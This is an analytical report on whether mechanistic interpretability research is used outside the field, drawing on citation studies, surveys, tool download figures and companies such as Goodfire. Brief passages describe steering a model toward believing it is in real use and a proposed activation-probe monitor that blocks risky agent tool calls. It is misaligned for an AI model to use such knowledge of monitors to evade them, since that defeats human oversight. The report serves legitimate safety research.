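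Lindsey shares the practical aims but also has reservations about proxy tasks. He told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, Christina Lu and others spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and asked only afterwards whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a proxy task. They think Lindsey's team can work this way because it has excellent judgement and is among the first to look inside each new model, access that most researchers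 don't have.

### Understanding as a long bet

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended patient basic science, arguing that important scientific work usually comes from open-ended curiosity and that asking researchers how their work will be useful within ten years steers them away from it. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. The commenter feared that a new generation of AI safety researchers would give up on fundamental progress without knowing what they had lost.

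Others replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that curiosity also drove the development of AI, including its dangers. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and say that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they expect the field to do too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. The examples of Newton and Darwin are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember the curiosity that led to discoveries, and Newton also spent years on alchemy.

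A better argument for patience is that the long project is making progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which appeared four days after the DeepMind team's announcement, compares two generations of circuits. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out another major type of component entirely. A newer approach explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and passes a slightly stricter test of whether the circuit is responsible for the behaviour. That is a large improvement, but the behaviours are still simple. The newer approach also relies on training models to be sparse, and Nanda and colleagues saw no sign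 that methods for building interpretable models would become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

Much of the ambitious work had failed because single neurons appeared to mix several concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had studied image-recognition networks with Chris Olah at OpenAI, argued that this appearance was largely mistaken. His working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), is that most neurons are readable as they are.

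Cammarata bases his case partly on a reinterpretation of a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car there for later layers to read back out. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads it back out, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He also retrained the old image model with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version.

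Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (each neuron has more than one, depending on the sign of its activity) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of each other during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job, and says he included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

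Reactions to the essay were sharply divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news story that draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another thought it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was hardly more than a hunch and left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of leading models' workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01%, and complained that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

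Hilton's figure and Cammarata's may not contradict each other. Saying what a neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how millions of neurons together produced a particular answer, and Hilton may have had the second task in mind. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supported the essay with a more technical study. It found that neurons in language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. This support is useful but not independent, since Cammarata is one of the five authors and all of them work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products.

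If Cammarata is right, the two laboratories may have turned away from full understanding just as it was becoming feasible. Outsiders would also benefit, because they could study an open-weight model without first training an SAE on it. So far the essay has attracted interest but no users. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership.

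### Where the views part

Better data on who uses interpretability would not settle all of this, because the different camps would count the same cases differently.

One disagreement is over whether simple methods count as the field's output. Nanda and colleagues present the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as a model of what interpretability researchers can achieve, but they also say it was not mechanistic interpretability, because the researchers used the model's internals to control it rather than understand it. By the same definition, the misuse probes in Gemini fall outside the field. Sceptics like Hendrycks and Hiscott can read this as an admission that reverse engineering has produced little of use. A company deciding whether to hire such researchers would probably not care about the distinction. In the broad technical sense of mechanistic interpretability, probes and steering count as the field's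 work, but the Gemini shutdown result does not, because anyone who could read the chain of thought might have found it.

People also disagree about whether colleagues in the same company count as outside users. Under this report's definition, Anthropic's release team is an outside user if it changes a decision because of a white-box finding, though no outside user could be closer to the producers. When the interpretability team investigates an incident itself and writes the report, the producers and the users are the same people. Amodei wants safer models and does not need independent customers, so this hardly matters to him. It is very important to the charge that the field serves itself, because a company can fund both the team and its users for years without anyone comparing the tools with an alternative. However, colleagues with a release deadline have good reason to ignore tools that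 waste their time.

The hardest disagreement is about whether use today predicts value later. Nanda and colleagues think present use is at least a guide, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check. They also think AGI may arrive within two to five years, which would leave little time for research that takes longer to become useful. The commenter who invoked Newton thinks early usefulness is almost no guide to the discoveries that matter most. The history of the linear probe gives this view some support, since the probe took about a decade to get from Alain and Bengio's paper to Gemini. Someone counting its commercial users in 2018 would probably have found none and might have dismissed it. But SAEs also had few users at first, and the team that spent most of 2024 on them later cut back.

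## What citations and surveys show

In *From Insights to Actions*, a study of language processing research, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) traced citations among 185,384 papers and surveyed 138 people about interpretability and analysis (IA), the research area that includes mechanistic interpretability. Most citations of IA papers came from outside IA. This is probably the best quantitative evidence against the view that interpretability researchers mostly write for each other, but it is weaker than it sounds, partly because of how citation shares work and partly because IA is so broad.

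### Building the citation network

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers that ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences in language processing, published from 2018 to 2023. They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to add every paper that cited these papers or was cited by them. The resulting network had 786,376 citations.

The researchers then identified interpretability papers by subject track. Both conferences sort submissions into tracks and have had an IA track since 2020. After the researchers merged tracks that had changed names, 27 remained, and IA was the sixth largest with 477 papers. Papers from elsewhere had no track, so the researchers trained a classifier to guess it from the title and abstract. The classifier did reasonably well on only 11 tracks, including IA, and they put everything else under "Other".

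Even then, the classifier was mediocre. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong assignments to a track and missed papers, was 0.61 out of 1. Mosbach and colleagues reply that many papers could plausibly go in several tracks, and that they mainly needed to tell IA from everything else. They ran two more checks of that distinction. The classifier correctly identified 82 of 105 interpretability papers named in the survey, and it matched human labels on 488 of another 556 papers. But all 68 errors in the second check were IA papers placed in other tracks, and the classifier found only 42% of the IA papers in that sample.

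When the classifier misses an IA paper, that paper's citations of other IA work count as coming from outside the field. This error seems to inflate the main result, though Mosbach and colleagues think it makes their positive results conservative.

A repeat of the count used only ACL and EMNLP papers whose tracks were known, so it did not depend on the classifier. These papers cited interpretability and analysis (IA) papers 2,283 times. Of those citations, 846 (37.1%) came from other IA papers and about 63% came from outside the track.

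### How much attention IA gets

A few famous papers can account for most of a track's citations, which makes averages misleading. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the citation success index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year.

Suppose that three interpretability papers have 1, 4 and 100 citations, and three translation papers have 2, 3 and 5. The index compares each interpretability paper with each translation paper, which makes nine pairs. The interpretability paper has more citations in five of them, so the index is 5/9, or 56%. The interpretability average is 35, more than ten times the translation average of about 3, because one paper has 100 citations.

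The real index for IA against machine translation in 2023 was 57.1%. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than IA that year. A typical IA paper therefore attracts somewhat more attention than a typical paper in most other tracks, and a few highly cited papers don't account for the difference.

The researchers also measured betweenness centrality, which is high for papers that connect otherwise distant parts of the network. For a paper $v$, it is

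$$BC(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest chains of citations between papers $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. Researchers usually divide the total by the number of pairs, which makes the values tiny in a large network. The median for IA papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the track on large language models at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

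Mosbach and colleagues take this to mean that IA is central to language processing. It does suggest that people in different subfields cite the same IA papers. But a paper on what models know about grammar could score highly because translation and dialogue researchers both mention it in their introductions, even if neither group changed its work because of it.

### Why an outside majority can mislead

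The share of a field's citations that come from outside depends heavily on the field's size, so it is not a direct test of insularity. In a hypothetical discipline of 1,000 papers, 50 (5%) come from one field. The discipline's papers cite that field's work 400 times, with 120 of the citations (30%) coming from the field itself and 280 (70%) from the rest of the discipline. The field's defenders can truthfully say that most of its citations come from outsiders, even though the field supplies 30% of them with only 5% of the papers.

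However, outsiders wrote 95% of the papers. If authors paid no attention to field boundaries when choosing what to cite, the field would supply about 5% of its own citations, or 20. It actually supplies 120:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.05} = \frac{120}{20} = 6$$

Mechanistic interpretability papers cite the field's own work six times as much as chance would predict. The difference per paper is even larger. A paper in the field cites this work 2.4 times on average (120/50), about eight times as often as a paper outside it, which averages about 0.3 citations (280/950).

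The same calculation works on the ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks, of which there are 6,994:

| | Invented field | IA at ACL and EMNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers | 5% | 6.8% |
| Share of its citations from outside | 70% | 62.9% |
| Share of its citations from itself | 30% | 37.1% |
| Self-citation compared with chance | 6 times | 5.4 times |

This estimate is rough because it assumes that IA papers have reference lists of ordinary length and ignores when each paper came out. It also does not show that IA is unusually inward-looking. People who study the same thing have good reasons to cite each other, so papers in almost any specialism would cite each other far more often than they would by chance.

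Mosbach and colleagues compared IA with other research tracks and found that its share of self-citations was roughly in the middle. This undermines the idea that interpretability researchers are exceptionally insular, but it also means that IA's share of outside citations is not unusually high. The comparison did not adjust for the size of each track, and a large track will cite itself more by chance alone. Adjusting for size might move IA up or down the ranking.

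Outside citations are also very uneven across topics. Among papers with known tracks, 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models were to IA work, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis, which detects opinions and emotions in text. When the researchers used the classifier to cover more papers, machine learning and efficient methods were also among the topics that cited IA work most. The people working on these topics are neighbouring specialists in the same discipline. Because the citation network was built from the papers of two language conferences, it provides little evidence about use by biologists, hospitals or regulators.

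### What the citing papers took from IA

Semantic Scholar automatically labels citations by purpose. Other papers cited the influential IA papers mostly as background, less often for their methods and least often to compare results. The most cited papers from all tracks were instead cited mainly for their methods. Many of them introduced a dataset or a model, which other researchers can hardly use without citing.

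Semantic Scholar also marks some citations as highly influential for the citing paper. Mosbach and colleagues looked for such citations of interpretability and analysis (IA) work in the 50 most cited papers outside IA, and found at least one in 22 of them. They concluded that the most influential work in language processing acknowledges IA findings but is probably not driven by them.

Sceptics can fairly cite this result, though 22 out of 50 is more than I would expect from a field that served only itself.

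 The 50 papers also include some that interpretability could hardly have driven, such as HotpotQA, a dataset of questions and answers.

To see how researchers who relied more heavily on IA work used it, Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that the classifier had placed outside IA. Semantic Scholar listed all of them as highly influenced by the ten most cited IA papers. Over a third proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias and to get models to learn from examples in the prompt. Mosbach and colleagues offer these as counterexamples to the claim that IA never leads to better models.

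The counterexamples are evidence that researchers outside the field use IA work, but weaker evidence that they use mechanistic interpretability. For instance, the bias papers cited datasets that test models for stereotypes, which researchers can use without looking at a model's activations. The classifier also missed many IA papers, so some of the 456 were probably IA papers themselves, and a new method in an IA paper may be another interpretability method.

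Orgad and colleagues, who include Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva from the original team, later gave a less positive summary of the study. They describe the impact of interpretability papers as mainly conceptual, and note that most citations do not credit the papers with changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

### What 138 people in language processing said

Conceptual influence may be valuable even when it isn't visible in a paper's methods. The survey, which ran from March to June 2024, is better evidence of this influence than the citations are. Of the 138 respondents, 61% did not work on IA. The typical respondent in this group used IA concepts "sometimes" in their daily work, while the typical IA researcher used them "often".

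Among outsiders, 65% said IA had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do, 60% said it had given them new research ideas, and 59% said it had helped them explain their own results. Only nine people in the whole sample said it did not affect their work. If these answers are accurate, the field has many outside users whom a search for software or products would miss.

Respondents considered IA research less important for building models. They tended to agree that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without IA findings, but not that it would have been impossible. For work on bias, 72% considered IA very important, as did 63% for work on reasoning and factuality. For engineering large language models, 31% considered it unimportant and 47% only somewhat important. This was the lowest rating among the survey's five areas, although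 model engineers are the people a developer would most want to help.

Respondents who worked on IA, read a lot of it or often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. This may be because they know the work better. Mosbach and colleagues suggest another reason: insiders judge the average paper, while outsiders have read only the famous ones. The two explanations are compatible, since a field can produce a few widely used results and many that hardly anyone uses.

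When the researchers asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned unified understanding. The next most common themes were practical usefulness, improvements to models and actionable results. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," disagreed that interpretability and analysis research should have to prove its usefulness.

The sample limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the survey. The researchers advertised it on mailing lists, on social media and through their own networks, so people who cared about interpretability were probably more likely to answer. About 41% of the respondents were PhD students. There were 27 industry researchers, but only one practitioner who was not a researcher. One respondent also objected that the questions covered whether IA was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. Casper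 also complained that this comparison was missing.

### How little of this is about mechanistic interpretability

Mosbach and colleagues count a paper as interpretability and analysis (IA) research if it aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally. This includes work on circuits and probes, as well as black-box studies of robustness, bias and training. They also included a 2023 EMNLP track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models". Including it may account for part of the growth they report, from 90 IA papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period.

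The study's own data suggest that mechanistic work was a small part of the interpretability and analysis (IA) research it covered. Survey respondents named 29 papers more than once as influences on their work. Five of these (17%) were about mechanistic interpretability, seven involved probing and ten analysed a model's representations, with some overlap. Mechanistic interpretability was not a leading theme among the 50 most cited IA papers.

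The starting sample also leaves out the places where the newer community publishes most: the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the BlackboxNLP workshop, forums such as LessWrong, and Anthropic's research posts. Papers from some of these places could still enter the network by citing an ACL or EMNLP paper, but the study did not measure the impact of the rest of their output.

It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Counting forum posts that mainly cite other forum posts would make the field look more insular. But the work on induction heads that influenced the Mamba architecture came from Anthropic, and a study centred on language conferences could easily miss a success like that. The sample also ends in 2023, before researchers had trained large SAEs on commercial models and before NLAs existed, and Mosbach and colleagues say their results cannot show the impact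 of today's work.

### Patents, news and policy documents

Citations from outside the research literature are closer to the evidence the sceptics want. Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, counted them for 21,104 papers from three language conferences, going back to 1979. GPT-4o assigned each paper to one of 25 topics. For each topic, Zhang divided the average number of mentions per paper by the average for all papers, so a score above 1 means papers on that topic are mentioned more than average.

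IA scored above 1 in both the media and policy documents. Zhang does not list it among the topics with a strong presence in patents. Those topics, such as machine translation and speech processing, tended to have practical applications. This pattern would make sense if outsiders were more interested in what IA reveals about language models than in its tools.

The policy result is based on small numbers. Zhang found only 1,223 references in policy documents, or about one for every 17 papers, so an above-average topic may still have very few. The database also counts think tank reports as policy documents, and the media figures include social media, where researchers often promote their own papers. Zhang's category is as broad as Mosbach's, so someone who cites a study in it, such as one on chatbot errors, has not necessarily used mechanistic interpretability research.

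### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The most recent survey to ask about mechanistic interpretability by name is in *Position*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had tried to explain a model. Four selected mechanistic interpretability, which is 9.3% of the sample, or 11.8% of the 34 who had used methods for explaining a model after training. Of those 34, 70.6% had used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

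The four positive answers from 34 respondents don't establish an adoption rate of about one in ten, because the question combined using a method in the project with studying it ("did you use / study"). A hospital engineer who applied a circuit-finding tool and a doctoral student who invented one would tick the same box. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, so some of the four may well have been producers of the research. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%.

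The survey also does not show whether mechanistic methods helped. About three-quarters of the 34 said that their explanation method had helped moderately or significantly, but this figure combines all methods, and feature attribution dominates. These answers also call for some caution, because almost a quarter either had not checked whether their explanations were correct or had assumed they were because they matched expectations, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

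Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the conferences that Mosbach and colleagues left out. About 19% of the papers were presented as primarily about mechanistic interpretability, and the share rose to 30% at ICLR 2025. Of all 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution and only 11% reported a study with human users.

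These figures support the complaint that the field rewards new methods, but they cover explainability in general. About 76% of the papers also claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance. The language model recorded only what papers claimed, and its answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25 they checked.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, reports that companies now regularly use explanation toolkits and adapt them to their own needs. It names older tools: IBM's AIX360 collection and two methods called SHAP and LIME, which work on almost any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Companies therefore want explanations, and black-box methods like these meet at least some of that demand.

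*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 AI safety specialists to rate 105 research areas by how much each would reduce severe harm and how far $10 million would advance it within two years. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" ranked 13th. Respondents considered a mechanistic understanding of how models reason important, but too hard to advance much with that budget. The results show funders what specialists hope for, but don't measure what anyone uses. Many areas also received only three or four ratings.

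### The study that is missing

A search found no citation study of mechanistic interpretability itself, though one may exist. The broader studies cannot replace such a study, which would not be especially hard to do.

The researchers would first have to decide which work counts as mechanistic interpretability. Searching for the phrase would not be enough. The database search by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka returned only 23 publications for 2024, whereas the language model used by Moshkovitz and colleagues identified more than 100 mechanistic papers at three conferences over roughly two years. A better study would classify papers by their content and include company research posts and forum articles. It would also report results separately for probes, SAEs and circuits, so that readers who disagree about what counts as mechanistic could calculate their own totals.

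A more accurate count of outsiders would classify citing authors by what each had published before. Mosbach and colleagues compared tracks instead, which can count interpretability researchers as outsiders when they submit papers to the machine-learning track.

A citation count doesn't distinguish papers that use a method from papers that only mention it, so someone would also have to read the sentences in which the citations appear. Suppose that two biology papers cite Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. One mentions it in the introduction as evidence that AI models are becoming easier to understand. The other trains a sparse autoencoder on a protein model and uses a feature to choose an experiment.

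The study would also need a baseline for chance. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations in their network joined authors from the same camp, either safety or ethics. To test whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the camp labels among the authors 1,000 times and recalculated the share each time. The same procedure would work for citations.

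*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) is a closer model because it examines citations and adjusts for the size of each subfield. After the adjustment, 86% of the citations that ecology papers received came from other ecology papers, compared with 69% in cancer research. Similar figures for mechanistic interpretability and several fields of about the same age would show whether an unusually large share of citations to interpretability papers come from within the field.

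The researchers should repeat the count for each year, because a single total cannot show whether outside use is keeping up with the field's own output.

Even a very good citation study would miss engineers, who seldom write papers. A survey could reach them if it recruited people by job rather than by interest in interpretability. It could ask which method they last used, what they compared it with and whether they still use it. Interviews might explain the answers. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes a project that interviews people for 15 to 30 minutes about how they use mechanistic interpretability and what frustrates them. The project is recruiting researchers, including some from other disciplines, so it may not reach many engineers either. No results seem to have appeared yet.

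## Who runs the tools and who pays for them

Software might reveal more than citations do about the engineers who use interpretability, because people usually install a package or visit a website before running one of its methods. Most of the field's main tools are public, and various services count their downloads or stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub). These counts show that people use the tools, but rarely show who those people are.

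### What the public tools do

Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released TransformerLens, a Python library for mechanistic interpretability, in 2022. It rebuilds language models so that researchers can read the activations at many points in the model, or change them and let the model continue running.

Another library, nnsight, does a similar job for neural networks in general and also works remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service for researchers. The researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read or change. nnsight records these steps as a graph and sends it to an NDIF server that already holds the model. The server runs the model with the changes and returns the results. Many people can therefore share one copy of a model, even one far too large for a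 university laboratory. NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, offers free access to models as large as DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The whole service runs on 32 graphics processors, so it cannot be supporting very heavy use.

People use SAELens to train and analyse sparse autoencoders. Those who do not want to train their own can download Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its open-weight Gemma models.

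Neuronpedia requires no installation. According to its *Introduction*, visitors can search SAE features, steer models and look at 8.6 million neurons from 10 models. Anthropic released code for training NLAs in 2026, and Neuronpedia runs two of Anthropic's NLAs for public use, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour. Neuronpedia also offers ready-made lenses for 36 models in a post on the *Jacobian Lens*, which credits Michael Hanna with maintaining the circuit-tracing library.

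The most recent figures are from spring 2026 or undated. The download counts come from the *transformer_lens* and *sae-lens* pages of DepScope, a service that rates software packages. The star counts come from Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* and from Ecosyste.ms, which both track open-source projects.

| Tool | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 19,775 downloads in a week | 17 April 2026 |
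| SAELens | 18,241 downloads in a week | Undated (version 6.43.0) |
| nnsight | 951 stars | Late May 2026 or after |
| Neuronpedia's code | 794 stars | 14 April 2026 |

### Why downloads do not identify users

Download records from PyPI, the main index of Python packages, do not identify the user's employer or purpose. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide to the index, lists the contents of each record: the time, the package, its version and the program that fetched it, among other technical details. A download also does not always represent a user. One of the guide's examples of a fetching program is bandersnatch, which copies packages to other servers without anyone intending to use them.

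Such programs can have a large effect on download counts. pepy.tech's *torchlens* charts downloads of another package that extracts activations, including downloads by automated software tests. The most popular version accounted for only 2.8% of downloads over three months. People mostly install the newest version, so such an even spread suggests that programs were also downloading many of the old ones.

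The download figures also overlap, because SAELens depends on TransformerLens and installing SAELens on a new computer downloads both. If the two weekly figures in the table covered the same week, and every SAELens download had included TransformerLens, only about 1,500 of the 19,775 TransformerLens downloads would have come from other installations. The true number is probably higher, but adding the two figures would certainly count many people twice.

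Courses also inflate download counts. If 40 students each do ten exercises in an online notebook that has to download the tool again every time, they generate 400 downloads. NDIF runs workshops and a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges. These are a sensible way to bring in outsiders, but download counts don't show whether a user is a biologist at her first workshop or a doctoral student in the field.

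Growth in downloads is hard to interpret for the same reasons. About a year before the figure in the table, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* listed 16,800 downloads of SAELens for one month. The newer weekly figure is equivalent to about 79,000 a month, more than four times as many. The number of users may well have grown, but there may also be more AI agents that run experiments and reinstall everything for each one.

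Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a package once and distribute it to hundreds of its engineers. Other people can apply the field's methods without its software. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a study of how language models use their layers, used nnsight to copy activations between runs and Hugging Face's general-purpose library for the logit lens. If it had needed only the logit lens, no count of interpretability tool users would have included it.

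### Signs of who the users are

Some indirect evidence suggests that Neuronpedia's users include interpretability researchers. Similarweb (2026), which estimates web traffic, listed LessWrong, Google DeepMind's site and the site where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research among the sites most similar to Neuronpedia in April 2026. After the NLAs went online, Neuronpedia let users edit the model's side of a conversation because Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote TransformerLens and helps maintain SAELens, requested it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia, and addressed the announcement to researchers actively working in the area.

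Papers are better evidence, because they state what their authors were trying to do. Here are four from the past year that cite TransformerLens:

- *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) separates the contributions that different parts of a language model make at each layer.
- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looks for circuits that explain why a model grading other models' answers changes its verdict when the format changes.
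- *Interpreto* (2025) presents another library for explaining language models.
- *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the field.

All four are about interpretability. The study of judges comes closest to meeting a need outside the field, since many developers rely on such judges. A review and a competing library can also reasonably cite TransformerLens without running it.

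Four papers that turned up in a search are weak evidence of who uses TransformerLens. Even if half the papers citing it came from outside the field, a random sample of four would include none of them one time in 16. A paper's subject also doesn't show its authors' backgrounds, so someone who had never worked on interpretability could have written any of these four.

NDIF would be a good place to study who uses interpretability tools, because it has an automated system for finding papers that cite or use its tools and asks users to email when they publish. Its home page mentions more than 110 papers, but a list on its citation page has 32, perhaps because the list is older or has stricter criteria. Classifying even those 32 papers by who wrote them would show more about users than another year of download figures.

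People outside the field are easier to find among the users of trained artefacts. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses Gemma Scope to study how a Gemma model handles financial text, and notes that such methods have an advantage where retraining a model is impractical, as in applied finance. *Neural Transparency* (2026), by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn at the MIT Media Lab, addresses a problem for people who write instructions for a personal chatbot, which is that they cannot easily foresee how it will behave. They presented their interpretability interface at a conference on user interfaces. In both cases, researchers used interpretability to study their own questions.

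### Who pays for free software

Users of the public tools mostly don't pay for them. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, a team at Northeastern University develops it, and a computing centre at the University of Illinois supplies the hardware, according to NDIF. Google DeepMind paid to train Gemma Scope. Decode Research, a small non-profit project, runs Neuronpedia and takes donations for it and for SAELens. Decode's page lists David Chanin, who maintains SAELens, as a donor. In Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode wrote that it had no plans to make money from the site.

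Government money, AI companies and supporters keep the tools going. This is normal for scientific software, but when a tool is free, its popularity is weak evidence that anyone would give up something else to have it.

### Goodfire and its customers

Companies that sell interpretability do face that test. The best known is Goodfire, where Nick Cammarata works. One of its founders, Tom McGrath, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team and, according to Contrary Research, started Goodfire to make interpretability "useful". In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025), Goodfire named Anthropic among the investors and promised to develop a platform called Ember with customers. In 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

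Goodfire now sells access to Silico, which it describes as a platform for understanding and debugging AI models. A customer can look for the features behind a model's predictions, change unwanted behaviour and monitor the model after release. An AI agent plans and runs some of the experiments. Customers must contact the company for access.

Being a customer can mean several things. In a pilot, a company tries the product on a limited problem, perhaps free of charge. A paid contract shows that it expects to get something for its money. In routine use, the tool keeps working on real tasks after the supplier's researchers have gone home, which is the strongest evidence that it is useful. Two of Goodfire's users have names:

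- **Prima Mente**, a healthcare AI start-up, was one of Goodfire's first customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This suggests a commercial relationship, though the work on its biological model was also a research collaboration.
- **Rakuten**, the Japanese internet company, appears in AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* as an example from a Goodfire conference talk. The task was to detect personal data in several languages. Of the two, it looks more like a candidate for routine use, because a filter for personal data is worth having only if it runs all the time. But a line about a talk is not enough to establish that it does, or what Rakuten pays.

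Goodfire says it uses its platform for its own research and works with customers in a shared environment. When Goodfire's researchers help run the tool, customers may be paying as much for the researchers' expertise as for the software. That would still be use outside the field, but it would be harder to expand than a product customers could run alone.

The results are all Goodfire's own claims. It told SiliconANGLE that it had halved a model's hallucinations, or invented statements, in one project. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises interventions about 90 times cheaper than using a language model as a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. It also advertises roughly 30% more viable candidates from a model that designs materials. The comparison with a judge is at least the kind sceptics have asked for, because many engineers would otherwise use one. However, Goodfire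 can choose which projects to advertise and which baseline to compare against.

The investment is much better documented than the sales. The investment shows investors expect a market, though some may simply want a stake in the research or its researchers.

Smaller sellers have even less to show. Glassbox is a Python package that combines circuit analysis with tools for complying with the EU's AI Act. The core is free, but the compliance part has a more restrictive licence, of a kind companies often use to reserve commercial rights. PyPI Stats (*glassbox-mech-interp*) recorded 820 downloads of the package in a month, over half of them in one week. OpenInterp (2026) had no customers yet for its planned business monitoring product, but aimed to have a test version by the end of 2026 with three "design partners", companies that help shape a product before it goes on general sale.

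### Monitoring agents at Barclays

The best-documented users in finance are Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, a British bank, who did not need to buy anything for their work. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), they applied several interpretability methods to financial text, which they believed nobody had done before. In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 a sentence about a company with good earnings and used the logit lens to follow its prediction for the stock price. The early layers ranked "fall" above "rise", and the later layers reversed this. They also used public SAEs for Gemma to look for features relevant to credit risk, bias and trading.

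GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than any model a bank would now choose for serious work. Tatsat and Shater wrote that these methods were not yet widely known or implemented in real financial systems, and that their views were not necessarily those of Barclays.

Their next project was closer to something a bank might want. An AI agent can call external tools, for instance to look up market data, place a trade or send a client's instruction. Ordinary logs show a mistaken call only after the agent has made it. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in a second paper called *Beyond the Black Box*, propose to check the model's activations first:

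1. Just before each action, the system averages the model's activations over the last 32 tokens.
2. SAEs split these averages into features at several layers.
3. One linear probe uses the features to estimate whether the step requires a tool. Another estimates whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk.
4. A monitor compares the estimates with what the agent is about to do. If the model seems to need a tool but has not planned to call one, the monitor pauses it. If the risk is high, the monitor blocks the action or asks a person to approve it.

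They built and tested the first three steps on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The fourth describes the deployed system they envisage.

A probe trained directly on the activations predicted tool use better than their combination of SAEs and probes. They still preferred the combination, because someone investigating an alarm could see which features had set it off, and a bank has to be able to explain its decisions to auditors and often to supervisors. Here an outsider chose the field's more distinctive product over a simpler and more accurate one. The example does not quite meet the test of preferring a white-box tool in practice, because nobody at the bank had to rely on the result.

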